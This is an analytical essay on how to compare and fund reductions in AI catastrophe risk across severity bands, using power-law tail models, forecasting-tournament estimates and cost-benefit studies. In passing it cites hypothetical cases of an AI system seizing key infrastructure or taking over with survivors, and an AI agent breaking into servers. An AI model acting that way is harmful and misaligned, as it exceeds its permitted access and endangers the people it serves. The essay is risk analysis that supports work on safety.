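Grilo's headline claim needs a further step, though, because "normal times" aren't a band of catastrophes. Taken literally, his curve implies a 98% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, but the superforecasters estimated 9%. Scaling the curve down to match their estimate leaves about a 91% chance of no such catastrophe. The expected value of saving a life is then about 0.91 in normal times and 35 in the severe band, so it is still nearly 40 times higher in the severe band.

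Grilo thought the tournament had exaggerated the risk of extinction. With his own guess of 0.1% by 2100, the index rises to 0.313, and he got 11.5% instead of 34.8%. The bands then favour severe catastrophes by 115 to 1. They favour milder catastrophes only if the index is above 1, as it is with some of his other numbers. He put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Combined with the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, or roughly 0.05% a year, this gives an index near 1.3 and favours the milder band by about 6 to 1. So his conclusion can still hold for nuclear war when harms are grouped into bands, but only for someone who agrees with him that nuclear extinction is almost impossible.

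### 800,000 deaths or 67.6 million

Grilo also applied power laws to AI in two online exchanges. In the first, before OpenAI released GPT-5, one commenter was willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. Another called this wild, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

Grilo replied that the true figure would be far higher, since 800,000 excludes deaths from disasters short of extinction. He assumed that deaths follow a power law with a tail index of 1.6 and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion, which gave an expected toll of 67.6 million.

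He was right that lesser disasters add to the total. But a power law's probabilities must add up to 100% above its minimum, and the only minimum that fits his two assumptions is 25.3 million deaths. His calculation therefore implies that releasing the model would certainly kill at least 25.3 million people, with an 11% chance of killing at least 100 million. Nobody in the exchange believed this. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors without any such disaster, which rules out a certain 25 million deaths but is almost no evidence for or against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

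The index of 1.6 also came from misreading the exponent in the war records. With the correct index of 0.6, the minimum drops to about 1,700 deaths. If the curve is cut off at 8 billion deaths, the expected toll is about 2 million, only 2.5 times the figure Grilo set out to correct.

### A 239% chance

In the second exchange, Michael Dickens gave what he called off-the-cuff probabilities of 30% that AI causes extinction and perhaps 20% that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years. On a power law with an index of 1.6, a disaster has a 2.5% chance of becoming ten times as large. For the chance of extinction to be 6%, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity would have to be 6% divided by 2.5%, or 239%.

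Grilo took this as a sign that the 6% was too high. Dickens instead thought the problem was the curve. In the scenario he considered most likely, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about 10% of people in the next ten years at around 1 in 1,000, far below his estimate for extinction.

With the corrected index of 0.6, the implied chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 24%. Unlike the earlier result, that is a possible probability, but it is still well above the total from Dickens's own numbers, which is about 6.1% and almost all extinction.

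No single power law can describe such beliefs. A power law that gives a 6.1% chance of at least 800 million deaths and a 6% chance of at least 8 billion has a tail index of about 0.007. Extended down to a single death, it gives only a 7% chance that AI kills anyone within ten years, although AI incidents have already killed people. Dickens expects many small harms, almost no chance of mid-sized ones, and a much larger chance of extinction.

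The point-density framing can't meaningfully compare that lump with other death tolls. On a smooth curve, doubling the width of every slice roughly doubles the expected deaths in each, so the ratio between any two slices stays about the same. But the lump's expected deaths don't change with the width of the slice around it. Suppose that Dickens's 1 in 1,000 is spread evenly between 800 million and 8 billion deaths, and the 6% sits at exactly 8 billion. With slices one death wide, extinction has about 4 trillion times the expected deaths of the slice at 800 million. With slices a million deaths wide, it has about 4 million times as many. Neither ratio is meaningful, because it depends on the width the analyst chooses.

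Severity bands avoid this problem. The band from 800 million to 8 billion deaths accounts for about 484 million expected deaths, 480 million of them from extinction. The analyst only has to make clear that the top band includes extinction, because a band that ended one death short of 8 billion would account for about 4 million expected deaths.

Grilo's population ratio makes the lump of probability at extinction even harder to see. If nobody survives, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and a power law gives zero probability to an infinite ratio. The tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors avoids the division by zero, but the choice of limit then largely determines the total expected value. With an index of 0.153, about 86% of that value comes from the last tenfold range of ratios before the cutoff, wherever the cutoff is.

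Grilo replied to Dickens that power laws, if anything, overstate the chance of extinction, because the probability has to reach zero at a 100% loss. But it has to be zero only for losses above 100%. At exactly 100%, the probability is the chance of extinction, which is what they were arguing about.

Grilo fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI disasters and got a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. Dickens's reply seems hard to refute. He argued that even someone 99% confident in this model would get most of their estimated extinction risk from the 1% chance that it is wrong. If the alternative is Dickens's own estimate of 30%, the combined chance is about 0.3%, or 76 times Grilo's figure. Uncertainty about the power law's index also raises the estimate. If the index is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.6, a disaster has on average a 0.8% chance of growing 1,000-fold,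 compared with 0.05% if the index is 1.1, the midpoint.

### A different mechanism for the largest events

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on layers of defence Grilo had criticised, raised a more general objection to the ratio model. He worried that its results depended heavily on the power law, which made very large events rare by assumption. He pointed to "dragon kings", events much larger than the rest of the record would predict, which tend to arise when the largest events have a cause that plays no part in the smaller ones. He thought a powerful new technology could easily be such a cause. He didn't find Grilo's tiny extinction estimates crazy for the current state of the world, but thought nearly all the risk came from technologies that would change that state.

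Past accidents could reveal little about the chance of a far deadlier one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 AI accidents a year each kill at least ten people, and their death tolls follow a power law with an index of 1.6. The yearly chance of one that kills at least 800 million people is about 2 in 100 billion. If a separate mechanism, such as an AI system taking control of key infrastructure, had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing that many, its chance would be over 4 million times as high, yet 1,000 years of accident records would probably contain no case of it.

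Grilo answered with cases in which the tail gets thinner instead. David Roodman had argued that the risk of extreme solar storms falls faster than a power law, and Grilo found the same pattern in his own data on the worst years of war. Those data also seemed to contain a dragon king, between 0.01% and 0.1% of the population killed in a year, just before the steep drop. He agreed that nobody can rule out dragon kings, but he thought that assuming they make severe catastrophes the better target would be assuming the conclusion.

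That is partly right, because a separate mechanism can be possible without being likely. But records of wars and solar storms can't be evidence against a mechanism that has never operated. Cotton-Barratt similarly noted that there are no data on catastrophes that wipe out large fractions of humanity, so everyone has to rely on theory.

Grilo also considered a heavier-tailed alternative, in which every tenfold band of the ratio is equally likely. He rejected it because it makes losing 99.99% to 99.999% of humanity in a year as likely as losing 90% to 99%. But on the curve he had fitted to the superforecasters' answers, the smaller loss is only 2.9 times as likely as the larger one.

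*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a theoretical model in which a control parameter varies at random, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on a system's safeguards. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss until the parameter crosses a critical value, when it jumps to a different state and the loss can be enormous. The resulting distribution of losses has a lump of probability at zero and a heavy tail, which is closer to what Dickens described than a single power law would be.

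Perrier's mathematics is less convincing than his picture. He treats two cases together. If the loss is greatest just past the threshold and shrinks further out, a power law does follow, but large losses then require the parameter to land close to the threshold, and his formula puts it further away. If the loss grows with distance from the threshold, the tail is heavy only if the parameter varies wildly, so he assumes most of what he is trying to explain. His worked example, a standard equation from catastrophe theory, doesn't produce a jump, because its stable state grows continuously from zero. His practical advice doesn't depend on these details. Engineers could keep the parameter well away from the threshold without waiting for accidents if they could identify it, but Perrier leaves open what it is.

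### The newest forecasts

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament are out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that have since resolved. Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than forecast on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

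The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel answered similar questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In September, the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models, which its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. The table gives median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills roughly a tenth of humanity or more.

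| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four leading AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts of 2022 and 2026 were different groups, so the drop from 12% to 5% doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The rapid row deserves more weight than the slow one because forecasters badly underestimated progress after 2022.

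These forecasts are about losing a tenth of humanity, a much less severe outcome than extinction. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. That was about a fifth of the chance superforecasters gave to an AI catastrophe, and a quarter of the chance experts gave. If the same proportions hold now, the experts' 2026 forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe implies about a 1% chance of extinction by 2100.

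The 2026 panel also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. A drop from 62% at 50 deaths to 2% at about 800 million implies a tail index of roughly 0.23, well below the index of about 0.6 for wars. With an index of 0.6, the chance at the higher threshold would be only about 0.005%, around 1/400 of the experts' forecast. The 62% also covers events that cause $100 billion in damage but kill fewer than 50 people, and excluding those would lower the index further. The experts evidently don't think of the largest events as ordinary accidents that happen to grow. For the smaller event, their written reasons were mostly errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

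Much higher estimates circulate in public. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, but gives them for "AI catastrophe", which need not mean extinction. The time frame can change too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the researcher's "within the next decade" and then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

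In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers had invited people who work on these risks, so a high figure is unsurprising. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment, in which people survive but don't control their future. A scale based on deaths would rate that outcome near the bottom, while Bostrom's rule could rate it near the top.

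An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. One safety researcher guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average if AI took over, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. If extinction happened within those people's lifetimes, it would account for only half of the expected deaths. A forecast of extinction alone would leave out the other half, which would come from takeovers with survivors.

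### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI. Insurers rely on past cases, but no past events resemble it. Astronomers estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining records of thousands of small impacts with a physical model, but nobody has such a model for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

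A good track record wouldn't help much either. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%, and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. A judge would need around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to tell from their scores which forecaster is better. Under the first rule, giving zero probability to an event that then happens brings a penalty that no later forecasts can make up for, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

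Shendruk likewise objects that a figure of 10% sounds scientific without having data behind it.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would make the risk worse, and the essay claims both. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Another reader raised a more serious problem for forecasters. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which requires an estimate of the risk without it. That is simple for an asteroid, but companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want that, so it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean for AI.

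The essay advised anyone who used the tournament's numbers to trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. That argument is weaker now, because the superforecasters have since turned out to be the worst at predicting AI progress. This doesn't prove that their extinction estimates were too low, since AI could advance quickly and remain safe. AI forecasters don't make the extinction estimates more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, but the benchmark can only score questions that resolve, and the problem with rare events applies to AI forecasters too.

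A very inaccurate forecast can still be useful for ranking bands, though. Suppose AI incidents with 50 to 500 deaths each kill 15,000 people by 2050. Extinction would have more expected deaths unless its probability by 2050 were below about 1 in 530,000. The 2022 estimates of extinction by AI from experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, but both were thousands of times above that level. Someone who agrees with Grilo, who puts the chance of extinction over the next ten years below one in a million, could reasonably reject this ranking. Most forecasters could be wrong by a factor of 100 and still rank the bands correctly, but they couldn't say how much money either band deserves.

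### Counting future generations

So far, extinction has counted as 8 billion deaths. Many people think it is far worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing. The following example uses a 1% chance of extinction, a 4% chance of a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people, and smaller incidents that kill a million in total. It then adds 800 billion future lives, 100 times the present population, to the losses from extinction.

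| Band | Expected loss, present lives only | With future lives | At or above this band, present lives only | At or above, with future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller incidents | 1 million | 1 million | 161 million | 8.16 billion |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 80 million | 80 million | 160 million | 8.16 billion |
| Extinction | 80 million | 8.08 billion | 80 million | 8.08 billion |

In the interval framing, extinction goes from tying with the middle band to outweighing it by about 100 to 1. That lead would shrink if one in 100 of the lesser catastrophes also left humanity permanently unable to recover. The middle band would then rise to 400 million, still only a twentieth of the top band.

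The cumulative totals always keep their order, but they become almost identical because each includes extinction, which now accounts for nearly all of the total. The table therefore no longer shows anything about smaller disasters. The cumulative probabilities don't change, because they don't depend on how bad an outcome is. Under maxipok, future generations matter only for justifying where the threshold is set.

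In the point-density framing, future lives make no difference for any catastrophe short of extinction, and the density has no meaningful value at extinction itself. Grilo avoided this by having the value of a life rise gradually with the population ratio, so that the future counts for something in every catastrophe. That assumption causes the whole reversal in bands. If all lives counted equally, the ability to save a life in the mild band would be worth about 2.9 times as much as in the severe band, because mild catastrophes are more likely. In bands, his model therefore supports Bostrom's focus on the worst catastrophes for anyone who gives the future this much weight, but not for someone who counts only present lives.

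Counting future lives can also make a tiny risk of extinction outweigh every other harm. If there could be 10 quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. The essay on unreliable probabilities compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. The ranking of harms then depends on a guess about the distant future multiplied by a probability that nobody can check.

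In *Against Maxipok*, published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) accept that the long-term future matters but reject the Maxipok rule, which they say assumes that futures fall into two clusters with little in between. In their example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the world government guarantees 95, while the status quo gives a 99% chance of 100, or 99 on average. Maxipok still favours the world government, because it puts futures worth 95 and 100 in the same band.

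## Comparing three interventions by cost and benefit

In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates how much a measure would lower expected harm across the whole severity curve, from single deaths to extinction, then divides the value of that reduction by the measure's cost to get the benefit-cost ratio. This method doesn't require a threshold like maxipok's.

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk, but Adler and colleagues note that agencies almost always use one value for everybody.

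Many analysts assess only one class of disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if an assessment includes losses outside that class, the total must include them too. Leaving them out undervalues any measure that also prevents smaller incidents.

### The area under the exceedance curve

Expected harm equals the area under the exceedance curve. This follows from counting deaths one at a time. An incident has a tenth death only if it kills at least ten people, so the expected number of tenth deaths is the probability of an incident that large. Adding these probabilities for the first death, the second, the third and so on gives the total expected deaths.

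TU Delft's two-accident example shows that this method works. The yearly chance of at least 10 deaths was 0.011, and the chance of 100 was 0.001. The first 10 deaths contribute 10 × 0.011 = 0.11 and the next 90 contribute 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, which gives the same 0.2 expected deaths a year as before.

The area also shows the benefit of capping the severity of incidents. A measure that stops every accident at 10 deaths removes the area to the right of 10, which is 0.09 expected deaths a year, though it prevents no accidents. This is slightly less than the 0.1 expected deaths from the larger accident, because its first ten victims still die. The area to the right of a threshold is therefore always smaller than the expected harm of the incidents above it. Readers can't judge these areas by eye on the logarithmic charts that engineers use, which greatly compress the right-hand side.

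### Three programmes

In this hypothetical example, AI causes 100 fatal incidents a year, with death tolls that follow a power law from one death to 8 billion. A funder can choose between three programmes, each of which halves the number of incidents in one band and does not affect the others. The band ratios for wars were also based on equal proportional cuts.

The formula for bands of Grilo's population ratio also gives the deaths in each band when multiplied by the 100 incidents a year. For example, with an index of 0.8, the lowest band has 400 × (100^0.2 − 1), or about 605, deaths a year.

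| Deaths per incident | Incidents a year, index 1.2 | Expected deaths a year, index 1.2 | Incidents a year, index 0.8 | Expected deaths a year, index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 99.6 | 361 | 97.5 | 605 |
| 100 to 1 million | 0.4 | 201 | 2.5 | 5,335 |
| Above 1 million | one in 158,000 years | 32 | one in 630 years | 31,900 |

With a few years of records, the two curves would be hard to tell apart, since nearly all incidents on both are in the lowest band. Yet the expected deaths in the top band differ by a factor of 1,000.

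The next table compares the programmes under each framing. The point-density rows divide the deaths each programme prevents by the width of its band. The cumulative rows show half of all expected deaths at or above the band's lower edge.

| Framing | Tail index | 1 to 100 | 100 to 1 million | Above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1.2 | 181 | 101 | 16 |
| Interval | 0.8 | 302 | 2,667 | 16,000 |
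| Point-density | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.000000002 |
| Point-density | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.003 | 0.000002 |
| Cumulative | 1.2 | 297 | 116 | 16 |
| Cumulative | 0.8 | 18,900 | 18,600 | 16,000 |

Only the interval rows show how many deaths each programme prevents, and they are the only rows where the ranking depends on the tail index. The other two framings rank the programme for the smallest incidents first on both curves. With an index of 0.8, the cumulative framing overstates the deaths that programme prevents by a factor of about 63, because it includes catastrophes the programme does not affect.

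The figures for the top band also depend on how the curve ends. If the curve continued past 8 billion and every larger value counted as extinction, this would add 9,600 expected deaths a year with an index of 0.8 and about one with an index of 1.2.

### Splitting a band

Suppose someone splits the table's middle band at 10,000 deaths. With an index of 1.2, the band's 201 expected deaths become 144 below the split and 57 above it. With an index of 0.8, its 5,335 expected deaths become 1,519 below and 3,816 above. Each part looks less important than the whole band did, although the risks are the same.

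Splitting a band can change which band ranks first. With an index of 1.2, splitting the lowest band at 5 deaths gives one band with 165 expected deaths and another with 196, so the middle band, with 201, now ranks first. A funder who picks the band with the most expected deaths would switch from small incidents to larger ones solely because of the split.

Comparing programmes avoids this problem. A programme that halves the number of incidents with 1 to 100 deaths prevents 181 deaths a year, however many rows the table has. Splitting the band should matter only if it reveals a narrower programme that someone could run.

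### Unequal costs

So far the programmes have had no price. Suppose they cost $100 million, $200 million and $1 billion a year.

| Programme | Yearly cost | Cost per death prevented, index 1.2 | Cost per death prevented, index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | $100 million | $554,000 | $331,000 |
| 100 to 1 million | $200 million | $2 million | $75,000 |
| Above 1 million | $1 billion | $63 million | $63,000 |

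At $10 million per death prevented, the programme against the largest incidents has a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.16 on the first curve, so it costs more than its benefits are worth. On the second curve the ratio is about 160, the highest of the three interventions.

Two programmes swap rank when the ratio of their costs equals the ratio of the deaths they prevent. With an index of 0.8, the top programme ranks above the middle one until it costs about six times as much, which here would be just under $1.2 billion. With an index of 1.2, the bottom programme ranks above the middle one until it costs 1.8 times as much, and above the top one until it costs 11 times as much.

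A funder who doesn't know the index can average the deaths prevented over both curves. At these costs, the top programme is the best buy if the heavier tail has more than about a 16% chance of being right, the middle programme is best between about 11% and 16%, and the bottom programme is best below about 11%. The funder's view of the tail therefore matters more than any plausible change in the budget.

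### Measures that affect several bands

The example assumed that each programme affects only one band, but few real measures do. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. Prevention lowers the whole exceedance curve, response lowers it beyond the size at which responders step in, and resilience lowers it only for the most severe incidents. A measure that stops incidents early removes harm from every higher band.

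| Layer | Effect in the example | Deaths prevented a year, index 1.2 | Deaths prevented a year, index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | halves incidents of every size | 297 | 18,900 |
| Response | stops half of the larger incidents at 100 deaths | 96 | 18,500 |
| Resilience | stops half of the largest incidents at 1 million deaths | 13 | 15,200 |

With the heavier tail, an early response prevents more deaths than the programme that halves the incidents above 1 million, even though the early response doesn't prevent any incidents. A regulator who counted incidents would see 100 a year before and after the early response was introduced, and might cancel it.

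The savings from different layers can't simply be added together, because prevention leaves fewer incidents for responders to stop. With an index of 0.8, prevention and response together would save about 28,200 lives a year, fewer than the sum of the two rows, 37,400.

### Does preventing minor incidents prevent major ones?

Factory managers have argued for almost a century about whether preventing minor accidents also prevents major ones. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Others drew his numbers as a triangle, and many safety managers concluded that cutting the minor accidents at the base would also cut the major ones at the top.

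The ratio alone can't support that conclusion, because most severity curves have more small incidents than large ones. In the example with an index of 0.8, there are 39 incidents with fewer than 100 deaths for each larger incident, and by assumption the bottom programme does nothing about the larger ones.

Better evidence comes from following workplaces over time. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that a death was more likely after a rise in less severe incidents. That supports using minor incidents as a warning sign, though poor management could cause both.

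The best-known counterexample is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

The triangle is therefore most believable when minor and major incidents have the same cause. An AI agent that breaks into a statistics server could do far more damage by breaking into a hospital server, so fixing that behaviour should prevent harm in several severity bands. Removing celebrity deepfakes probably does very little to prevent engineered pandemics, because the two have different causes.

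The bottom programme can prevent more deaths through a small effect on the largest incidents than through its direct effect. With an index of 0.8, it directly prevents 302 deaths a year. If it also reduced incidents that kill more than 1 million people by 1%, it would prevent another 319 a year. With an index of 1.2, the same 1% reduction would prevent one death every three years.

### Accumulating harm

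Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a different link between the bands. Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. Kasirzadeh argues that a series of smaller disruptions could also gradually weaken society until a modest trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

The argument has four steps. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as a fault in one AI model. It spreads to other systems that rely on the model's output. Feedback then amplifies it, as when governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, citizens resist, and governments tighten control again. Finally, the system passes a tipping point, beyond which a small push can change it completely.

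Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave society unable to cope with another crisis.

The scenario is a thought experiment without probabilities. Its main assumption is that damage builds up faster than societies repair it. Kasirzadeh's diagram shows partial recoveries within an overall trend towards greater fragility. If institutions recovered fully between shocks, the same incidents would never add up to a collapse.

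If the argument is right, a table of separate incidents puts the harm in the wrong row. Suppose accumulated small incidents create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a collapse that kills 80 million people. That adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, far more than the 361 or 605 attributed to the lowest band. Halving the small incidents wouldn't necessarily halve this added risk. It might remove nearly all of the risk near a tipping point and almost none far from one.

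### Small incidents as warnings

The opposite worry is that small incidents make people prepare for large ones, so preventing the small ones could leave society more exposed. The Medicare breach did little direct harm, but Australia responded with plans to make companies report misaligned behaviour. The COVID-19 pandemic had a similar effect on British planning. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) calls the pandemic the most significant risk to have occurred in recent years and prioritises preparing for future pandemics, including ones from unknown pathogens.

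In the example with an index of 0.8, this effect could cancel the bottom programme's benefit. If preventing half of the small incidents made governments complacent enough to raise the risk of incidents that kill more than 1 million people by 1%, the 319 extra expected deaths would outweigh the 302 prevented. Nobody has measured such an effect for AI, so it is uncertain whether the programme would reduce expected deaths overall.

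The warning value of harmful incidents is a poor reason to let people get hurt, because near misses can provide the same warning without victims. Pairing prevention with a duty to report near misses would help preserve those warnings. A developer who quietly fixes a fault prevents the next incident of that kind, but other developers with the same fault learn nothing. Warnings can also lose their force when people see AI fraud every week and come to accept it, as the banks' tolerance for steady losses suggests they may.

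### How much to spend against extinction

Published analyses usually settle these questions by choosing one band. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, chose the extinction band. He started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Experts often put the risk from AI at least that high, so he asked how much spending a similar calculation would justify.

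In his model, AI has one chance to kill everybody, at the end of a period of about ten years, and people can give up some of their consumption to make that less likely. The baseline assumptions are:

- The chance of extinction without any spending is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person.
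- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if Jones also counts one future generation the size of today's population.

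He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other main assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce.

These figures are much too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. People should pay no more than that to remove the whole risk, yet his baseline policy spends 15.8% of GDP a year to remove a third of it. With GDP at $85,000 per person, the policy costs about $134,000 per person over the ten years, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

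The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of reduced consumption as if they were one. With that corrected, the baseline case justifies no spending at all. The initial risk would have to be above about 2.4% for any spending to pay off. At an initial risk of 10%, the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP. Counting one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, not 29.5%.

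AI safety may still be worth funding after the correction. Jones assumes that spending a whole year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, would lower the chance of extinction by only a quarter of a percentage point. The first few billion dollars could easily reduce the risk by much more per dollar. His model also leaves out every disaster with survivors, so it undervalues measures that would also prevent those disasters.

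### Disasters that kill at least 5 billion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use a slightly wider band, covering any event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over ten years, based mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord.

That includes a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Some of that 10% may not belong in a band defined by deaths, since most people could survive a takeover.

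They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they judge, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
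3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit-cost ratio is therefore about 1.6. With assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points and a discount rate of 3%, it is over 20. The calculation excludes deaths in other countries and gives future generations no special weight. They think this makes the case acceptable to voters, who wouldn't tolerate the extreme sacrifices that some arguments about the distant future seem to require.

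The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. The paper defends it by imagining many possible versions of the world and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is a larger claim than it sounds, because it means removing about 5% of the total risk. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at 0.062 percentage points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were half the estimate.

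The AI part of the package needs to achieve much less to justify its cost. It costs at most $10 billion and would pay for itself by lowering the ten-year risk by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. At Jones's baseline, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $9 trillion, more than 20 times the cost of their whole package. This gap affects the answer far more than the difference between 5 billion deaths and extinction.

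For pandemics, the choice of band hardly matters. According to a footnote, the measures are worthwhile even if they only prevent outbreaks about as bad as COVID-19. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures cost. If such a pandemic occurs about once a century, the measures would have to remove only a fifth of the risk to justify their cost. Any protection against far worse pandemics would be an additional benefit.

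Most of the package's cost is for measures against pandemics. Large pandemics have happened before, so the case for this spending doesn't depend on the probability of an unprecedented disaster. That argument doesn't work for AI, which has no comparable record of large disasters.

### What governments tell their analysts

There is little official guidance on rare, very large losses. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government guidance that departments must follow when they propose significant spending, tells analysts to consider such tail risks "proportionately" and gives a potential pandemic as an example. It warns that two common ways of showing uncertainty often miss these risks: confidence intervals and the P90 value, which outcomes exceed only one time in ten.

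A P90 value can be badly misleading, as the three programmes show. With an index of 0.8, incidents above 1 million deaths account for 84% of expected deaths but happen in only about 0.16% of years. A P90 value for yearly deaths would leave them out, as would a 99th-percentile value or the Green Book's usual central estimate, which is the most likely value. The Green Book allows analysts to use an expected value instead, but warns that the probabilities are often subjective.

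When nobody can agree on a probability, it is more useful to calculate a switching value, the value at which an option stops being worth its cost. The Green Book requires analysts to do this for the option they prefer. The programme against the largest incidents costs $1 billion a year, so if each life is valued at $10 million, it has to prevent 100 deaths a year. Assuming such incidents kill 20 million people on average, the programme breaks even when their yearly chance is 1 in 100,000. Officials then only have to decide whether the risk is higher or lower than that.

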